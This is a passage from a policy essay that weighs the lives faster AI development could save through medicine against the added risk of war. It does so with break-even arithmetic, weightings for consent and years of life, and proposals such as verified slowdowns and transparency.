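Counting a three-year setback lowers the break-even increase in the chance of war from 6.2 percentage points to 5.2 for a war that kills ten million people, and hardly changes it for one that kills a billion. The setback matters most for small wars. The deaths from a war that killed 100,000 people could never cancel the gain from acceleration on their own, but with the setback included, the war would cancel it if acceleration raised the chance of such a war by about 32 points. A sabotage campaign that killed nobody but caused the same setback would cancel the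 gain at 33 points.

Three years is only an illustration. In the strike simulations, the victim's government could avoid most of the delay by concentrating the remaining compute in one company, but that company would be trying to reach superintelligence and might have little compute to spare for drug research. Medical benefits could therefore be delayed longer than frontier AI. A war could also lead governments to spend more on military systems, which could speed up some kinds of AI without bringing cures any closer.

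#### Years of life instead of deaths

If we count only deaths, extending a 90-year-old's life by one year offsets a child's death from starvation. Suppose instead that we count years of life, and that ordinary medical progress gives each person it saves another ten years, while the average victim of a war or famine loses 40. Each war death then counts as much as four deaths that AI prevents, and the break-even probability for a ten-million-death war falls from 6.2 percentage points to about 1.6.

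This adjustment would disappear if AI cured aging, because the 90-year-old would gain about as many years as the child. *L* would then also be far larger than 1 percent of deaths, since most people now die of age-related diseases. Anyone who justifies speed by assuming the rejuvenation Bostrom hopes for should also assume it when valuing the lives a war would take.

### Which risks belong in the sum

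The rule requires the difference between the chance of war with faster AI and the chance with slower AI, both measured up to the same distant date. The total risk of war, or even just the part that comes from AI, would be too large, because most of either risk would still exist if AI came a year later.

Faster AI can also reduce expected war deaths. If Kreps is right that the wait for AGI is dangerous, and each ambiguous year of waiting carries a 0.5 percent chance of a war that kills ten million people, ending the wait a year early saves 50,000 expected lives. Those lives would count as a benefit of speed, along with its medical benefits.

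#### The risks of slowing down

A slowdown could also lead to war, through disputes over enforcement or a sudden leap in AI capabilities after a pause. Suppose a race carries a 3 percent chance of a war that would kill ten million people, while a negotiated slowdown carries a 1 percent chance because of arguments about inspections. Acceleration then adds two percentage points of risk, or 200,000 expected deaths. If a badly designed slowdown carried a 4 percent chance, acceleration would save lives both by reducing the risk of war and by bringing the benefits of AI sooner.

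Even a proposal to slow down AI can arouse suspicion. In September 2026 American AI executives called for "pacing the frontier", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called this a "Cold War tactic". Such an accusation is far less serious than war, but it suggests that a proposal from the leading country may not reassure a country that is behind, which could suspect the leader of trying to protect its position.

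The harm from a slowdown also depends on how long it lasts. In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to a long period of little progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of stopping for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. If a planned one-year pause had a 5 percent chance of lasting 20 years, the expected delay would be almost two years, and the expected number of lives lost would rise from 620,000 to about 1.2 million. Estimates should include that chance as a longer expected delay rather than treat every pause as permanent.

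The choice of baseline can decide the argument. Bostrom's 97 percent comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. In that comparison, hardly any war could outweigh the benefits. Even a war certain to kill half of humanity would leave an average of 700 years of life per person, compared with 40 without superintelligence. Much less is at stake in a choice between this year and next year, and few people in the dispute over speed propose giving up AI forever.

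#### Counting each death once

Jones reports that AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Readers can't tell from a single number like this which dangers the researchers had in mind. If some were thinking of a nuclear war that AI provoked, an analyst who adds a separate risk of, say, 1 percent for such wars counts them twice.

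Rendall and colleagues treat war and loss of control as separate dangers of a race, which makes it easier to avoid counting the same deaths twice. But a war could make governments drop safety rules and lose control of their AI, and fear of losing control could cause a war. One solution is to estimate the chance of war first, then the chance of losing control with and without a war. If a war would raise the chance of losing control from 5 to 8 percent, only the extra three percentage points should be counted as harm from war.

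Bloomberg expects a Taiwan war to cost $10.6 trillion, which would be equivalent to about a million lives at the $10 million that American agencies typically place on a life. But some of that loss would harm people by making food and medicine unaffordable, so counting both the lost income and the resulting infant deaths at full value would count part of the harm twice. Counting war's economic damage but not the wealth that faster AI creates would also bias the comparison against faster AI.

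#### One state's choice and the world's pace

When one country slows down, the world slows down by less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes a game in which two companies choose how fast to develop AI, and the frontier is the more advanced company's level. If the leader stops, the frontier starts moving again once the follower catches up. Suppose the United States paused for a year while China, seven months behind, continued at its previous speed. The frontier would end up seven months behind schedule instead of 12, so the delay would lead to about 360,000 lives lost instead of 620,000.

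The effect on the risk of war could be much larger than the effect on the frontier, because China would have overtaken the United States. Which government felt safer would depend on how each viewed the change. A joint slowdown would affect relations between the two countries differently, even if it delayed the frontier by the same seven months. An account of the policy therefore needs to count separately how far it moves the frontier and how it changes the gap between states.

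Agreeing on a joint slowdown is difficult even among companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that it can still be an equilibrium for two companies to race at full speed even if safety improves almost as fast as AI can. So one state's restraint, or better safety research, would not necessarily slow everyone else.

The benefits also depend on whose interests are counted. A national government may highly value the advantage that the winner gains in Roussel and colleagues' model. But if the count covers lives worldwide, power that one state gains at another's expense isn't a benefit and shouldn't be counted alongside the deaths that better medicine prevents.

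#### Very small probabilities

If a fraction of a percentage point decides the answer, a single best guess will hide how uncertain that answer is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a year's acceleration raises the risk of an all-out nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance that it lowers it by 0.03. If such a war would kill three billion people, the average effect is 300,000 extra deaths, and acceleration still prevents more deaths than it causes when *L* is 620,000. No evidence could tell whether the first figure should be 0.05 or 0.08, but at 0.08 the average effect would be 750,000 extra deaths, and acceleration would cause more deaths than it prevented.

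An honest account would show both results and the assumptions behind them, and would calculate expected deaths from averages instead of medians. But the analyst should be able to explain how acceleration would lead to each war. If two causal paths have opposite effects and nobody knows which is larger, a precise figure for the net effect would be misleading.

### Known deaths and speculative wars

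People who favor speed can fairly object that patients are dying now, whereas a war over AI has never happened and may never happen. Anyone could block any useful technology by multiplying a large enough death toll by a tiny, invented probability.

This is a good reason to distrust claims about tiny changes in risk, but the benefits of faster AI are hard to measure too. Today's deaths are certain, while the number that faster AI would prevent is a forecast that depends on scientific discoveries, clinical trials and whether poor countries could afford the results. Bostrom admits that AI short of full AGI is unlikely to bring a large, quick drop in the death rate. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, already exist, and governments have come close to using them. If someone rejects an effect of 0.02 points on nuclear war because nobody has measured it, it's fair to ask how they know that AI will prevent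 1 percent of deaths and not 0.1 percent.

The objection is most persuasive when the connection with war is vague. The possibility that AI might increase tensions is too weak a reason to give up the benefits of a treatment that already works in trials. The objection is weaker against a plan to build a superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival would have an obvious reason to attack.

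#### Imposing a risk on other people

Critics of haste object to the calculation itself because it leaves out consent. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, but a heart patient can agree to the operation, and only the patient dies if it fails. Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for the chance of a cure, let alone asked the families.

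Both write about AI that kills everyone, but their objection also applies to war. Most of the people who would starve after a large nuclear war didn't choose to race, and many of them might be the last to get the new medicines.

Supporters of speed can reply that a government that slows AI also imposes its choice on people, such as cancer patients, without their consent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off is a reason to go faster. This argument is serious, but it assumes that they would share in the benefits. A war would also hit poor people hardest, so its victims should get the same extra weight.

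How much consent matters depends partly on whether causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Someone who thinks it is might require acceleration to save several times as many lives as it risks, while others would just compare the totals. If each expected war death counted three times as much as a death that AI fails to prevent, the break-even probability for a ten-million-death war would fall from 6.2 percentage points to about 2.1. The choice of weight is a moral judgment that more data about wars wouldn't settle.

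Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 96 percent chance of extinction still raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, because people live so long in the few scenarios where they survive. Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people would accept a risk anywhere near that high. When Bostrom tests preferences that put less value on very long lives, he finds that they favor somewhat longer waits but don't change the overall pattern. The calculation covers only people alive today. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, and for them the difference between a terrible war and extinction could be enormous.

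Yudkowsky also argues that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI designed for a narrow purpose could save many of the same patients without anyone building superintelligence, which would reduce *L*. If narrow medical AI could prevent 80 percent of the deaths that a general acceleration would prevent, only the other 20 percent should count as a benefit of the general acceleration. *L* would fall from 620,000 to 124,000, and the acceptable rise in the chance of war would fall with it. It isn't clear how close narrow tools could come to 80 percent, because general models already do much of the work in scientific research.

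### Making a given speed less dangerous

Governments can change the balance of risks and benefits without changing the speed of AI. Suppose accelerating AI by a year would save 620,000 lives but raise the chance of a war that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That increase amounts to a million expected deaths, more than the number of lives saved. If better nuclear safeguards and reliable crisis communication halved the increase, the added expected deaths would fall to 500,000 and acceleration would save 120,000 lives on balance.

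These measures would also help if AI didn't speed up. If the chance of a billion-death war was already 1 percent, cutting that chance by a tenth would save a million expected lives, more than the year of faster AI would save. A government should take such measures whatever it decides about speed. For the same reason, supporters of speed shouldn't count those lives as a benefit of acceleration unless the measures wouldn't happen without it.

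A state's aims in developing AI can also matter more than its speed. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes Ord's argument that China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States approached a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. Convincing China that the United States wasn't seeking such a technology would weaken that incentive without slowing AI. Ord sees verification as the main obstacle to an agreement, so better ways to verify AI activity could lower the risk of war at any speed of development.

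Some proposals combine slower AI development with more transparency. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies would continue toward superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the plan, wants companies to be transparent about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The slowdown would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, while the transparency might make war less likely without sacrificing many. An assessment should count the effects of each separately, because governments could adopt the transparency alone.

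*Against racing to AGI* expresses optimism that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of what states hope to gain by racing, at much lower risk. If cooperation preserved 80 percent of a year's gain, it would give up 124,000 lives. It would offset that loss if it lowered the chance of a war that kills ten million people by 1.24 percentage points, or of one that kills a billion by 0.0124 points. Giving up the whole year's gain would require reductions five times as large.

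If cooperation failed, the fallback could restore some of the risk of war. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Slowing China down could add more or less risk of war depending on the method. Tighter export controls would probably add less than sabotage, even if both delayed China equally.

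Bostrom's preferred schedule, a fast approach to AGI followed by a short pause before full deployment, has a similar problem. The pause would come when one state had AGI and its rivals didn't know how it would use it. Rivals might attack during the pause, and the state with AGI might attack anyone about to catch up. If two rival states paused together under inspection, as Bostrom suggests for a close race, they could do the same safety work with less reason to fear each other.
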